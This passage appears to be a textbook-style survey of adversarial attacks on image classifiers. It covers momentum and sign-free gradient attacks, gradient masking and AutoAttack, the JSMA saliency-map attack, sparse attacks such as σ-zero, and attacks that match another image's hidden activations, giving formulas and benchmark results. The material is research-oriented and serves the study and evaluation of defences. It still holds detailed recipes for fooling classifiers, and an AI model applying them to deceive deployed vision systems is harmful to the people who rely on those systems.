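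Network size strongly affected the results of training against PGD. The smallest MNIST networks learned to give every image the same label, although they could learn to classify digits when trained on clean images. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary, which has to separate whole boxes around the training images instead of single points. The training is also slow, because seven-step PGD needs seven gradient calculations to build the adversarial images and an eighth to update the weights.

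### Momentum and transfer between models

Iteration helps a white-box attacker but can hurt a black-box attacker who works through a substitute model. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that FGSM underfits the substitute while BIM overfits it, ending in regions of error that other models do not share. MI-FGSM is their proposed remedy. It keeps a running sum g of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

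gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the past the attack keeps. Setting μ to 0 gives BIM, while setting it to 1 weights every past gradient equally and produced the best transfer.

Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly, with ε = 16/255 and 10 steps. These are the success rates for images made on Inception v3:

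| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

As the number of steps grew, BIM's success on other models fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Successive MI-FGSM steps also pointed in more similar directions, which supports the idea that momentum carries the attack past regions peculiar to one model. But Dong and colleagues mention the simpler possibility that the perturbation's larger L2 size alone helps it transfer. Its L2 size is larger because steps in similar directions push more pixels to the edge of the bound.

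Attacking several models at once further improved the success rate on held-out models. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three normally trained networks and used MI-FGSM to attack the combined model, which fooled a held-out Inception v3 on 87.9% of images. Using six models, including adversarially trained ones, they fooled held-out adversarially trained networks on 23.3% to 40.3% of images. The method won both attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference.

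Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. They again used 1,000 images, ε = 16/255 and 10 steps, but generated the adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tested them on twelve other models, five of which had defences. Their published averages include ResNet-50 itself, which makes attacks that transfer poorly look stronger. The last column below excludes ResNet-50.

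| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | VGG-16 | ViT | Mean of the 12 other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 65.4% |

The order of the first three attacks is the same as in 2017. VMI-FGSM and GRA are later methods that also use the gradients at nearby images, which makes the direction less dependent on the details of one network. Transfer is much weaker to ViT, a vision transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, than to VGG-16, a convolutional network like ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues also found that some newer methods did no better than established ones once the settings matched, and they suspect unfair comparisons in the original papers. (Other transfer attacks aim at a model's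 hidden layers instead of its loss.)

### Dropping the sign

Using the sign of the gradient is the best choice for a single step that uses the whole L∞ bound, but that doesn't make it the best choice for a series of small steps. According to Mądry and colleagues, the practical reason to keep the sign is that it makes the step size easier to choose. Input gradients can be tiny and vary greatly in size, but a signed step always moves each pixel by α.

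The cost is a change of direction. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, calculated the angle θ between a gradient g and its sign. If g has D entries, none of them zero, then

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√D · ‖g‖₂)

For g = (0.5, 0.1), the angle between the gradient and its sign is 33.7°. The angle is zero when all the entries have the same size, and it approaches 90° when one entry is far larger than the rest in a large image. If the entries follow a bell curve, it is about 37°. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* by noting that, with two pixels, a signed step can take only eight directions, and in practice only four, since gradient entries are rarely exactly zero.

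The sign can be a better choice than the raw gradient even when the angle between them is large. Suppose again that g = (0.5, 0.1), with α = 1. The signed step (1, 1) raises a linear loss by 0.6. A step of the same L2 length along the gradient is about (1.39, 0.28), which raises the loss by 0.72. If ε is 1, however, clipping reduces that step to (1, 0.28) and the gain to 0.53. The raw gradient is therefore better only until the coordinates with large gradient entries reach the bound.

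Cheng and colleagues rescale the gradient to the length of the signed step, or choose a scale that limits how many pixels are clipped. They report that this improves untargeted black-box attacks by 9.5% on average and 27.5% at most. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues train a small network to choose the scale at each step. The 2026 benchmark gives some independent support for keeping information about gradient size. A variant of BIM that takes larger steps on pixels with larger gradients averaged about 26% on the twelve other models, against 22% for BIM. However, a momentum attack that replaces the sign with a smoother function averaged 31%, slightly below MI-FGSM's 33%.

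White-box attacks gain less. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, first removed the sign from PGD and changed nothing else. After seven steps against a robust CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 44.54%, compared with 43.19% for ordinary PGD, so the attack had become weaker. They blame clipping, which discards most of the size information as soon as pixels reach the edge. Their alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a hidden perturbation u that can grow beyond the bound, and clips only the copy that it shows to the network:

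uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + α·∇ₓL(x + clip(uₜ), y)

A pixel pushed far past the edge then needs several opposing gradients to bring it back, whereas ordinary PGD would move it inwards after one. RGD lowered accuracy in this test to 42.88%. Across 19 combinations of model, dataset and bound, it matched or beat signed PGD every time, by at most 1.15 percentage points. These tests allowed only seven steps, with step sizes tuned for each method. So PGD doesn't need the sign, but keeping it weakens a white-box attack very little. Dropping the sign wouldn't make the two-pixel attack from (0, 0) succeed either, since the raw gradient is also the same for both pixels.

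### Gradient masking

All these attacks depend on a useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves. The classifier is still vulnerable, because changing a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. This problem is called gradient masking, and it also occurs in very confident networks and after catastrophic overfitting. The repeated routing calculation in capsule networks can also cause it.

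Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to attack through such a component. Their backward-pass approximation runs the real model forwards, including the rounding, so the loss is correct. In the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of the rounding with that of a smooth function that gives similar outputs. Rounding changes a pixel very little, so the simplest substitute is the function that returns its input, whose derivative is 1. This gives PGD a usable, though slightly wrong, gradient. For defences that alter the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one major conference and found that seven relied on masking, of which they broke six completely and one partially.

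Several test results point to masking:

- A one-step attack causes more errors than a many-step attack with the same bound.
- A black-box attack causes more errors than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker could have used the same images.
- Accuracy stays high as ε grows, or stays above zero with no bound at all.
- Random search finds misclassified images where the gradient attack found none.

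A defence that shows none of these signs may still mask its gradients, because each sign appears only if some other attack succeeds.

AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) standardises part of this checking. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD with momentum that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One of these raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other targets particular wrong classes with a loss based on ratios between logit differences, which does not flatten out when the network is very confident. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. AutoAttack needs no manual tuning, so its results are comparable across models, and RobustBench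 uses it to rank them. But its fixed set of attacks does not include an approximation for a rounding step or any other unusual component, so defences that use one still need an attack designed for them.

Doldo and colleagues found that the adaptive PGD in AutoAttack was often no stronger than PGD with a fixed step, and that fixed-step PGD usually came within 1% of the full AutoAttack result on ImageNet. They tested adversarially trained models, whose gradients are informative, but AutoAttack's combination of attacks matters most when gradients are uninformative.

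Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 has risen from 45.8% for the first PGD-trained network to 75.28% for the best model in Bunzel's compilation. Under attack, that model still misclassifies nearly a quarter of the test images, although people see little or no change at this bound.

### A defence from reinforcement learning

A recent defence shows how much measured robustness depends on the choice of attack. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. During training, the network picks a label according to its own probabilities half the time and completely at random the other half, and it receives a reward of 1 if the label is right. A six-layer network trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 88.50% clean accuracy, compared with 90.74% for ordinary training. Under PGD with an L2 limit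 of 7.0, its accuracy was 55.77%, compared with 5.00% for the ordinarily trained network.

Zou and colleagues also ran other attacks and retrained both kinds of network with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement | Ordinary + adversarial | Reinforcement + adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 limit 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
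| PGD, L∞ limit 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| AutoAttack's PGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |
| L2 PGD images made on the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |

For reinforcement learning alone, these results are strong evidence of gradient masking. Images made on the ordinary network cut the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%, while PGD with full access to the reinforcement-trained network only cut it to 55.77%. Its accuracy also fell by just 15 percentage points as the L2 limit grew from 0.5 to 7.0. Zou and colleagues accept that misclassified images still exist nearby and that their training only makes these images harder to find.

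They trace the effect to smaller and less stable gradients. The cosine between successive PGD gradients was about 0.8 on the ordinary network and about −0.2 on the reinforcement-trained one, where each step therefore partly undid the previous one. The two-pixel attack has the same problem in an extreme form, with a cosine of −1. The size of the gradient should matter less than they suggest, because L2 PGD divides each gradient by its length before stepping. The steps had a fixed length of 0.3, and shortening them would have been an obvious test. AutoAttack's PGD does shorten its steps, and the reinforcement-trained network's advantage almost disappeared against it.

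The main PGD test also seems too weak in general. An ordinary, undefended ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy under it, even at fourteen times the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the network's smoother design, but undefended networks normally fail almost at once. Doldo and colleagues, for instance, needed a median of three steps to fool a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The ordinary six-layer network also did better against AutoAttack's PGD than against plain PGD, although Zou and colleagues give a limit of 7.0 for both. Comparisons between the two networks under the same attack are therefore more reliable than comparisons between attacks.

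The combination with adversarial training is more promising, since it also improved accuracy under Square Attack and on transferred images, neither of which uses the defended network's gradients. But reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 passes through the data and ordinary training for 100, so longer training might explain some of the gain. Both versions also used single-step FGSM training at 3/255, which is a weak baseline. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the combination scored 17.95% against AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD, slightly lower than the 19.02% for ordinary adversarial training. Zou and colleagues leave attacks designed for their method to future work.

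## Changing a few pixels chosen by a saliency map

Unlike gradient-sign attacks, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) turns a few pixels fully white or fully black and leaves the rest unchanged. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) designed it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* to produce a chosen wrong label while keeping the number of changed pixels (the L0 size) as small as possible.

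### The forward derivative

Papernot and colleagues differentiate every output of the network rather than the loss. They call the resulting Jacobian matrix the forward derivative. Its entry ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output for class j changes as pixel i brightens. For a digit classifier with 10 outputs and 784 pixels, the matrix has 7,840 entries.

The loss gradient is one particular mixture of these entries. If Zⱼ is the logit of class j and pⱼ its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

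∂L/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ · ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ − ∂Z_y/∂xᵢ

When the network is almost certain of the correct class y, the two terms nearly cancel and the gradient vanishes. The forward derivative keeps the classes separate, so the attacker can combine them to suit the goal. Papernot and colleagues point out that the method also works on unsupervised networks, where the attacker aims for a particular output instead of a class label. Later researchers used it to target capsules.

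The forward derivative is named for the order of calculation. Papernot and colleagues start at the pixels, work out how fast the output of each first-layer unit changes with them, and then apply the chain rule layer by layer up to the network's output. Backpropagation gives the same derivatives.

They illustrated the idea with a tiny network that had learned the logical AND of two inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. The inputs (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43) both round to (1, 0), so the correct output for both is 0. The network returned 0.11 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Its derivative with respect to the second input is small over much of the input range but large in a narrow band near these two points. An attacker can therefore use the derivative to find which inputs are easy to push over the boundary and which way to push them.

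### The saliency rule

Let t be the target class. For each pixel i, the attack takes two numbers from the forward derivative:

αᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over every class j other than t

Brightening pixel i helps if αᵢ is positive, so the target's output rises, and βᵢ is negative, so the sum of the other outputs falls. A pixel that meets both conditions scores αᵢ·|βᵢ|, and every other pixel scores 0. These scores make up the saliency map. Because the score is a product, it favours pixels that have a sizeable effect on both the target's output and the others. A pixel with α = 3 and β = −3 scores 9, while one with α = 8 and β = −1 scores only 8, although it raises the target's output much faster.

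An attacker who wants to darken pixels reverses the conditions. The target class's derivative αᵢ must be negative, the sum βᵢ of the other classes' derivatives must be positive, and the score is |αᵢ|·βᵢ.

In practice very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs. They add the two α values, add the two β values, and apply the same rule to the sums. Their example has these derivatives:

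| | α (target class) | β (all other classes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

Pixel 1 fails because it very slightly raises the outputs for the other classes, and pixel 2 fails because it slightly lowers the target's output. Each offsets the other's flaw, so the pair gets a high score.

An MNIST image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of pixels. Larger groups would offer more ways to compensate, but there are about 80 million groups of three.

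### The algorithm

Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Score every pair of available pixels and pick the best one.
3. Change both pixels by θ.
4. Remove any pixel that has reached 0 or 1 from the search.

The attack stops when the network assigns the target label, when it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels, or when it has no pixels left to change. Papernot and colleagues usually set θ to 1, which turns both pixels white in one step. Smaller values made the attack change more pixels. They set the limit at 14.5% of the image, which allows 56 rounds and 112 pixels, because a higher limit barely improved the success rate.

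This is a greedy search. It recomputes the derivative after every change, as BIM does, but never undoes a change that turns out to be unnecessary.

### Logits or probabilities

The outputs Fⱼ can be either the class probabilities or the logits. Papernot and colleagues used the logits because they found that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which are a poor guide to how the network's units respond to each pixel.

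The choice between probabilities and logits also matters algebraically. Probabilities add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0, and β is exactly −α. This makes the second condition redundant and reduces the score to α². The best pair is then the two pixels with the largest target derivatives, which the attacker can find without comparing pairs. Logits have no fixed sum, so using them requires both the second condition and the search over pairs.

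Later tests gave conflicting results on which version is better. Carlini and Wagner ran both with a random target class. On MNIST, the softmax version changed fewer pixels on average (45, against 56 for the logit version), but on CIFAR-10 it changed more (110 against 58). Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, used the easiest target class for each image and found the softmax version better on both datasets. It changed 17.9 pixels on MNIST, against 52.0 for the logit version, and 15.5 against 42.2 on CIFAR-10.

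### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. They took 10,000 images from each of the MNIST training, validation and test sets and tried to turn each image into all nine wrong digits, making 270,000 attacks. On the test images, 97.05% of the attacks succeeded, and the successful ones changed 4.03% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The average over all attacks, including failures, was 4.45%. Each attack took less than a second. The results for the other two sets were almost the same, so it made little difference whether the network had trained on the image.

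Some digits were much easier to attack than others. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were the easiest to turn into other digits, and images of 0, 2 and 8 were the hardest. The hardest targets to reach were 1 and 7. This is probably because the attack only adds white, so it can thicken a thin digit but cannot erase the strokes of a full one. The class probabilities during the attacks fit this explanation, since difficult pairs of digits needed many changes to leave the original class but then about as many as other pairs to reach the target.

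Papernot and colleagues also found that the share of zero entries in the first saliency map roughly matched how hard each pair of digits was to attack. They suggested that a defender could use this measure to find vulnerable images without running the attack.

Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attacks and changing 3.62% of the pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing white pixels takes away information the network needs to recognise any digit, including the target. A simpler reason may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves few pixels to darken. When Wiyatno and Xu set no limit on the number of pixels and accepted the easiest target, darkening always succeeded on MNIST and needed 16.9 pixels, compared with 17.9 for brightening.

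Papernot and colleagues also tried a simple form of adversarial training. They added 18,000 attacked images to the training set, trained a new network and attacked it again. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%, so the defence made the attack harder but did not stop it.

### Whether people can still read the digits

If an attack changes a 3 so much that it becomes a real 8, a classifier that labels it an 8 is correct. To check whether people still recognized the original digits, Papernot and colleagues showed original and attacked images to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

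Seventy-four participants identified the digits in unaltered images correctly 95.3% of the time. Another 184 participants saw attacked images with varying numbers of white pixels added. They were right about 90% of the time when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the image, and 71% of the time when it had changed more. A further test varied θ, the amount by which each altered pixel changed. Participants read the digits as accurately as in the original images when θ was 0.7 or less.

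The changes that JSMA normally makes do not hide the digit from most people, but at full strength they roughly doubled the share of digits that people misread, from about 5% to 10%. People can also see the added pixels easily. Papernot and colleagues noticed that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in attacked digits than in clean ones. A detector could use this difference, although they had no reason to think it would work on other kinds of image.

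### Wasted pixels and large images

Carlini and Wagner showed that JSMA changes many more pixels than it has to. JSMA gradually adds pixels to the set it changes, whereas their own L0 attack starts with every pixel and removes them one at a time. This attack first finds a change with a small L2 norm that causes a misclassification. It then estimates how much each pixel's change contributed, permanently restores the least useful pixel to its original value, and searches again with the rest, repeating until the search fails.

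They tested the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with no limit on the number of changes. The table gives the average number of pixels changed for the easiest, a random, and the hardest target class.

| Attack | MNIST: easiest / random / hardest | CIFAR-10: easiest / random / hardest |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA on logits | 20 / 56 / 180 | 20 / 58 / 150 |
| JSMA on softmax | 17 / 45 / 100 | 25 / 110 / 240 |
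| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 |

All the attacks succeeded on every image, except for JSMA on logits with the hardest MNIST target, which succeeded on 98%. There it had to change 180 pixels, or 23% of the image, well above the level at which Papernot and colleagues' participants began to misread digits. JSMA was, however, two to ten times faster, though only after Carlini and Wagner had made its code 50 times faster.

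Papernot and colleagues also ran JSMA on an entirely black image, and the results for targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 looked like those digits. They took this as evidence that the saliency map finds the features that define a class. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their stronger attacks, however, none of the results looked like a digit. The network evidently needs much less than a recognisable digit to assign the target class, and JSMA had changed the image more than necessary.

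JSMA needs too much computation to run on ImageNet. A photograph for Inception v3 has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, which form about 36 billion pairs, and the attack has to score every pair in each round. Carlini and Wagner tried dropping the pair search, but the success rate fell sharply, so they recorded JSMA as failing on every image. Their own attack always succeeded, changing an average of 48 pixels when any wrong label was acceptable and 410 when the target label was chosen at random.

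### Attacking without a target

JSMA needs a target class, and a poor choice can make the attack take much longer. Wiyatno and Xu proposed two versions that don't need one. Non-targeted JSMA reverses the saliency rule to select pixels whose change lowers the correct class's output and raises the others, and it stops at the first wrong label. Maximal JSMA scores every pair of pixels for every class, decides from the signs whether to brighten or darken the pair, and makes the change with the highest score. It also records the direction in which it last moved each pixel to avoid undoing its own changes. On an MNIST image, it compares about 3 million scores in the first round, ten times as many as the original JSMA.

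The table shows the average number of pixels changed by attacks that used softmax outputs and full-strength changes. The networks had been trained by distillation, which means they learned to copy the output probabilities of other networks. For the original attack, Wiyatno and Xu counted only the target class that took the fewest rounds.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
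| JSMA, brightening | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| JSMA, darkening | 16.9 | 32.3 | 19.3 |
| Non-targeted JSMA, brightening | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Maximal JSMA | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

Maximal JSMA changed the fewest pixels on MNIST but not on the other two datasets. However, the comparison favours the original attack, because an attacker has to run it against all nine wrong classes to find the easiest. The maximal version changed nearly as few pixels in a single run.

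Wiyatno and Xu also made the changes less conspicuous by changing pixel values in steps of 0.1 and limiting each pixel's total change to 0.5. On MNIST, this cut the average L2 size of maximal JSMA's perturbations from 3.04 to 1.71. However, the number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, and the success rate fell from 100% to 98.2%.

### Irrelevant classes and distilled networks

The saliency rule treats all classes other than the target alike. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel whose change would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA on logits does not change this pixel, although the least likely class has no realistic chance of becoming the label.

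*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) addresses this weakness with weighted JSMA, which reduces the influence of low-probability classes on the saliency map. If the least likely class has a probability of 0.001, for example, its rise of 15 counts as only 0.015, which almost any partner pixel can outweigh. The paper also derives a second version, Taylor JSMA, from a similar argument. In preliminary comparisons, both versions reached the target faster than the original attack.

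The choice between logits and probabilities became important with defensive distillation, which trains one network to copy another. Training divides the copying network's logits by a temperature, such as 100, and the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to compensate. Removing the division at test time makes its softmax so confident that the derivatives round to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. This effect, called gradient masking, almost completely stops JSMA when it uses softmax probabilities. Wiyatno and Xu found that the brightening attack succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST images and 4.5% of CIFAR-10 images using probabilities, but on every image using logits.

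Carlini and Wagner had reported that JSMA on logits fails too, arguing that larger logits magnify irrelevant differences between unlikely classes. Scale alone cannot stop the attack, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every score by 10,000 without changing the scores' signs or ranking. Other differences between the networks or the code must explain the disagreement. Both groups agree that defensive distillation does not work. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack succeeded on every image against the distilled networks. For random MNIST targets, it changed 19 pixels on average, compared with 16 on the undistilled network.

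### Sparse attacks since JSMA

Newer attacks that change few pixels, known as sparse attacks, use repeated gradient steps in place of a search over pairs. The obstacle is that the L0 size is a count, so it jumps between whole numbers and has no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth approximation:

‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the sum is close to the number of substantial changes. The attack, also called σ-zero, takes gradient steps that lower this sum and the correct class's lead over the other classes. After each step, it sets every change smaller than a threshold back to zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the network and lowers it otherwise. Unlike JSMA, it can undo a pixel change that is no longer needed.

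On two MNIST networks trained to resist attack, σ-zero changed a median of 16 pixels on one and 9 on the other. Carlini and Wagner reported that JSMA, with the easiest target, changed a mean of 17 to 20 pixels on an undefended network. σ-zero therefore needed no more changes than JSMA, even on harder models, though comparing a median with a mean is only a rough guide. Its results on colour datasets can't be compared with JSMA's pixel counts, because σ-zero counts the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately.

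The gain in speed is clearest on ImageNet. Against a ResNet-18, σ-zero changed a median of 5 values and took about 1.2 seconds per image. The closest competitor changed 7 values and took almost four minutes. (These medians are somewhat low because an image that the network already misclassifies counts as needing no changes.)

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) fixes in advance how many pixels may change and looks for the most damaging changes. It splits the perturbation into the amount each pixel would change and a mask of zeros and ones that selects which pixels do change. PGD's signed steps update the amounts. For the mask, the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel, adjusts the scores by gradient ascent and selects the pixels with the highest scores. If the selection stays the same for three rounds without success, the attack draws new scores at random.

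Zhong and Liu tested CIFAR-10 networks against attacks that changed 20 pixels, about 2% of the image. They combined Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a black-box random-search attack, the way AutoAttack combines its attacks. The table lists the most robust network they tested for each kind of training. An L1 limit bounds the sum of the sizes of all changes.

| Trained against | No attack | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Combined |
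|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ attacks, 8/255 | 84.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| L2 attacks, 0.5 | 91.8% | 15.8% | 18.8% | 14.1% |
| L1 attacks, 12 | 80.7% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Sparse-PGD | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Resistance to gradient-sign attacks does not carry over to sparse ones. Training with Sparse-PGD itself helps far more, but in the last row, random search caused about twice as many errors as the white-box attack. This suggests gradient masking, so a better white-box attack might reduce the 61.7% considerably.

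*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) ranked attacks under equal conditions, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its score compares the size of the perturbations an attack finds with the smallest that any attack found for the same image, so 100% means no other attack did better on any image. Among L0 attacks, σ-zero came first, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. The next best on CIFAR-10 scored 85.3%. Three of σ-zero's designers also worked on the benchmark, but its code is public and the margin is wide.

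The benchmark lists JSMA among its attacks but gives no L0 score for it, and the tests of σ-zero and Sparse-PGD leave it out. The evidence that newer attacks have overtaken it is therefore mostly indirect, apart from Carlini and Wagner's comparison. JSMA's saliency map is still useful as a component of other attacks. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) divides attacks into interchangeable parts, including the loss, the saliency map and the measure of perturbation size. An attack assembled from these parts can apply JSMA's map to the derivatives or use them unaltered.

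## Attacking internal outputs instead of the label

Gradient-sign and saliency attacks can target the output of almost any unit inside the network instead of the label, because the attacker needs only a quantity that varies smoothly with the pixels. The attacker runs the forward pass only as far as that unit, then backpropagates from there to the pixels.

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the outputs of the units in one hidden layer, and let S be the set of units that the attacker wants to change. The simplest objective adds up their outputs:

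J(x + δ) = Σ hᵢ(x + δ), summed over every i in S

To suppress these units, the attacker makes J as small as possible within the usual bound. The one-step and many-step attacks are the same as before, with J in place of the loss:

δ = −ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x))

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ)))

Changing the minus signs to plus signs activates the units instead.

JSMA also works here, because the forward derivative contains a separate derivative for each output. For each pair of pixels, the attacker adds up the derivatives of the outputs in S and, separately, those of the outputs outside S. The best pair to change lowers the outputs in S and raises the others. Only the stopping rule must change, because there is no target label to reach. The attack can instead stop when J falls below a chosen threshold.

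Switching units off is often easier than switching them on. A ReLU unit that outputs zero has a gradient of zero, so the attacker gets no information about how to activate it. The attacker can avoid this problem by targeting the weighted sum that enters the ReLU.

### When the label changes

Suppressing the units in S does not necessarily change the label. The exact condition is easy to derive if the class scores are weighted sums of the hidden outputs, as they are in the last layer of most classifiers. Let y be the current label and r the class with the second-highest score. Let dᵢ be the weight of unit i in the score of y minus its weight in the score of r, so a unit with a positive dᵢ favours y. The label changes if

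Σ dᵢ·(hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x + δ)) > Z_y(x) − Z_r(x)

The left side is the total weighted change in the hidden outputs, and the right side is the original gap between the top two scores. The sum covers every unit in the layer, including those outside S, because the perturbation usually changes them as well. (The label can also change to a third class, which has its own weights and its own gap.)

Suppose a layer has three units. The score of y is 3h₁ + 2h₂ and the score of r is 4h₃. The attacker targets only h₁, and for simplicity we assume the other two units stay the same.

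| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Score of y | Score of r | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 | y |
| Image A, attacked | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | r |
| Image B, original | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 | y |
| Image B, attacked | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | y |

On image A, the weighted change is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which exceeds the gap of 1.0. On image B, the attack switches h₁ off completely, but the weighted change is only 2.4 and the gap is 3.0, so the contribution from h₂ is enough to keep the label. To change the label, the attacker would have to add h₂ to S and reduce h₂ below 0.6.

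The attacker could avoid this failure by weighting each output by dᵢ instead of equally. But that weighted sum is the gap between the two class scores, apart from a constant, so the attack would be an ordinary label attack again.

Attacking internal outputs has a less certain effect on the label, but it can avoid a component between those outputs and the label that spoils the gradient. In a capsule network, for example, an attacker can target the votes and so avoid differentiating through the routing calculation. Some models, such as the stacked capsule autoencoder, have no labels to attack, so the attacker has to target object capsules instead. The objective may also be easier to optimise when fewer layers separate it from the pixels.

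### Matching another image's hidden activity

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, targeted a whole layer at once. They took a source image and a guide image from a different class, then looked for a small change to the source that would give it nearly the same hidden activity as the guide. If φ(x) is the list of outputs in the chosen layer and g is the guide image, the attacker's problem is to

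minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(g)‖₂² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Every unit in the layer belongs to S, and each has its own target value. No class label appears in the formula.

Most experiments used CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with ε = 10/255. The main target was FC7, the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units. Sabour and colleagues also attacked earlier layers, sometimes with a larger ε. They optimised the images with L-BFGS and could not see the guide in any of the altered images.

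In a test with 100 random pairs of images, CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label and gave it the guide's label 95% of the time. Five other networks, including GoogLeNet and two trained partly or wholly on photographs of places, gave it the guide's label 97% to 100% of the time. Matching the last hidden layer therefore nearly always changed the label to the guide's, although the objective did not require it. The flip condition predicts this, because a close enough match in every unit leaves nothing outside S to support the original class. The effect transferred less well to other networks, which on average misclassified 54% of the altered images, usually without choosing the guide's class.

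The match was close by several measures. For 71% of the pairs on CaffeNet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images, measured by FC7 activity. Only 12% of the FC7 units active for an altered image or its source were active for both, compared with 39% for Szegedy and colleagues' label attack. In statistical tests, the hidden activity of the altered images fell well within the range of natural images near the guide, so a defender who looks for unusual hidden activity would have trouble detecting them.

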